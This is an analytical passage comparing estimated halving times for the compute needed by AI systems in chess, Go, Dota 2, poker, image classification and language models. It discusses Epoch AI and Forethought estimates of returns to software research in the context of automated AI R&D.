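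For every field except chess, the halving time in this table comes from an earlier study or from a calculation based on one, so the table can't independently confirm those rates. The vision figure comes from Erdil and Besiroglu, and the reinforcement learning figure is Dorner's estimate for Atari. In each of those four fields, the fitted value of *r* also depends on a single growth rate and on prior assumptions about which values were plausible.

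The record of Stockfish's progress contains 255 measurements. To turn Elo into compute, the paper treats a gain of Δ points as an efficiency factor of e^(Δ/142.987), so each doubling of compute is worth 142.987 × ln 2, or 99 points. That is higher than most values found for modern chess engines, but the ratings come from Stockfish's tests against its own earlier versions, which inflate the gains. On this scale, the 631-point gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 is 6.4 halvings in eight years, a halving time of 15 months. Hippke's direct comparison of the same versions gave 19 months, so the conversion seems to remove some but not all of the inflation. The paper's 55% also gives about 15 months if read as a continuous rate, which suggests that this is the right reading.

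Research effort in chess is measured by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network of volunteers' computers that evaluates changes to Stockfish. The number of tests grew by 23% a year, which gives a simple ratio of 2.4. A more careful fit to the whole series gives 0.83. The simple ratio is inaccurate because growth was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work, gives the chess result more weight than the others because the chess data are the best.

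The value of *r* matters mainly for automated research. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, their progress would speed up if *r* were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. In this model, efficiency has to mean the compute needed to run a system. Epoch AI notes that the vision data concern training and the reinforcement learning data concern samples, so neither fits the model exactly.

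On this measure, the one game with good data has lower estimated returns than any other field. However, the uncertainties overlap, and the inputs are different units of effort (Fishtest tests and research paper authors). The paper's published cases did not include language models.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) surveys halving times and ranks game playing and translation as the fastest, followed by language models at 8 months, image recognition at 15 to 16 months, and algorithms in general. Its figures for algorithms in general come from a study of many classes of algorithm, not only those used in AI. On large problems, close to half of the classes had barely improved over several decades, about a quarter had halving times of one to three years, and another quarter had times under a year. The median improvement was 28% a year, or a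 halving time of 34 months.

Forethought's ranking of game playing depends on the pair estimates for Go and Dota 2, which it describes as rougher and shorter than the image figure. The survey also lists Atari, but sets it apart because it counts samples. It doesn't use chess to compare rates. If Stockfish, at 15 to 19 months, and Atari, at 10 to 18, were included, some games would rank before language models and others after them. The survey also puts Go level with the faster translation estimate, so Dota 2 is the only game in it that has a shorter halving time than every task outside games.

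Forethought gives most weight to language models, partly because the estimate for them uses far more data. It combines the 8 months for training with an informal estimate of nearly 4 months for the cost of running a model, and settles on about 6 months for both. The 4-month figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. The survey also cites a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI that found returns to research at least as high for language models as for vision. As with SAT solvers, that result alone would not show which field had the shorter halving time.

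### The best case for games

Go provides the strongest evidence that a game improved faster. The techniques Wu tested in KataGo cut training compute 9.1-fold in 15 months, a halving time of 4.7 months. In total, KataGo used 10 to 50 times less training compute than other open programs.

The case that Go improved faster than image classification is stronger when both are measured over exactly the same months. From December 2017 to February 2019, the ImageNet record fell only from 12.9 units of compute to 10.8, a 1.2-fold improvement. At that rate, the compute needed would halve every 58 months. The compute needed for Go halved about twelve times as fast.

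But those months were unusually poor for ImageNet, and they came just after a breakthrough in Go. If the 15-month period starts just before MobileNet's release in April 2017, the ImageNet record falls from 61.4 units to 10.8, a 5.7-fold gain and a halving time of 6 months. Go's 4.7 months is still shorter, but only by about a fifth. This is probably the fairer comparison, because the Go figure also comes from a period when people were making and measuring large savings. With the full 50-fold saving, Go's halving time would be 2.7 months, less than half of ImageNet's.

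The cases for Dota 2 and poker are weaker. The compute needed for Dota 2 halved only 2.3 times. If its training had become no more efficient over the next five years, the halving time for the whole period would be 27 months. Poker's halving time of 2.6 months covers a longer period, but it leaves out the compute the newer program used for search and starts from a program that had to obey contest rules.

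Outside games, the fastest long-running estimates are for language models. Benchmark scores imply halving times of 3 to 7 months, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's estimate of 6.6 months covers six years. That rate is close to Go's and has lasted much longer, although developers count better training data as part of the gain. The evidence that games progress faster than image classification is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they progress faster than AI tasks in general. Hernandez and Brown suspected that image recognition, language and games would show similar progress if all three had good data, but they were less confident of this than of their measurements.

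Go could still show a shorter halving time than image classification over a longer period. ImageNet's record covers about seven years, and halving every 16 months for that long gives 5.25 halvings, or about a 38-fold saving. The 50-fold saving for Go already exceeds that. Starting from the 9.1-fold saving, Go training would need to become only about four times as efficient over the remaining five years and nine months. To match the 9-month estimate for ImageNet, it would need a further 13-fold gain on the 50-fold saving, or a 71-fold gain on the 9.1-fold saving. No published figures show whether later versions of KataGo achieved any of these gains.
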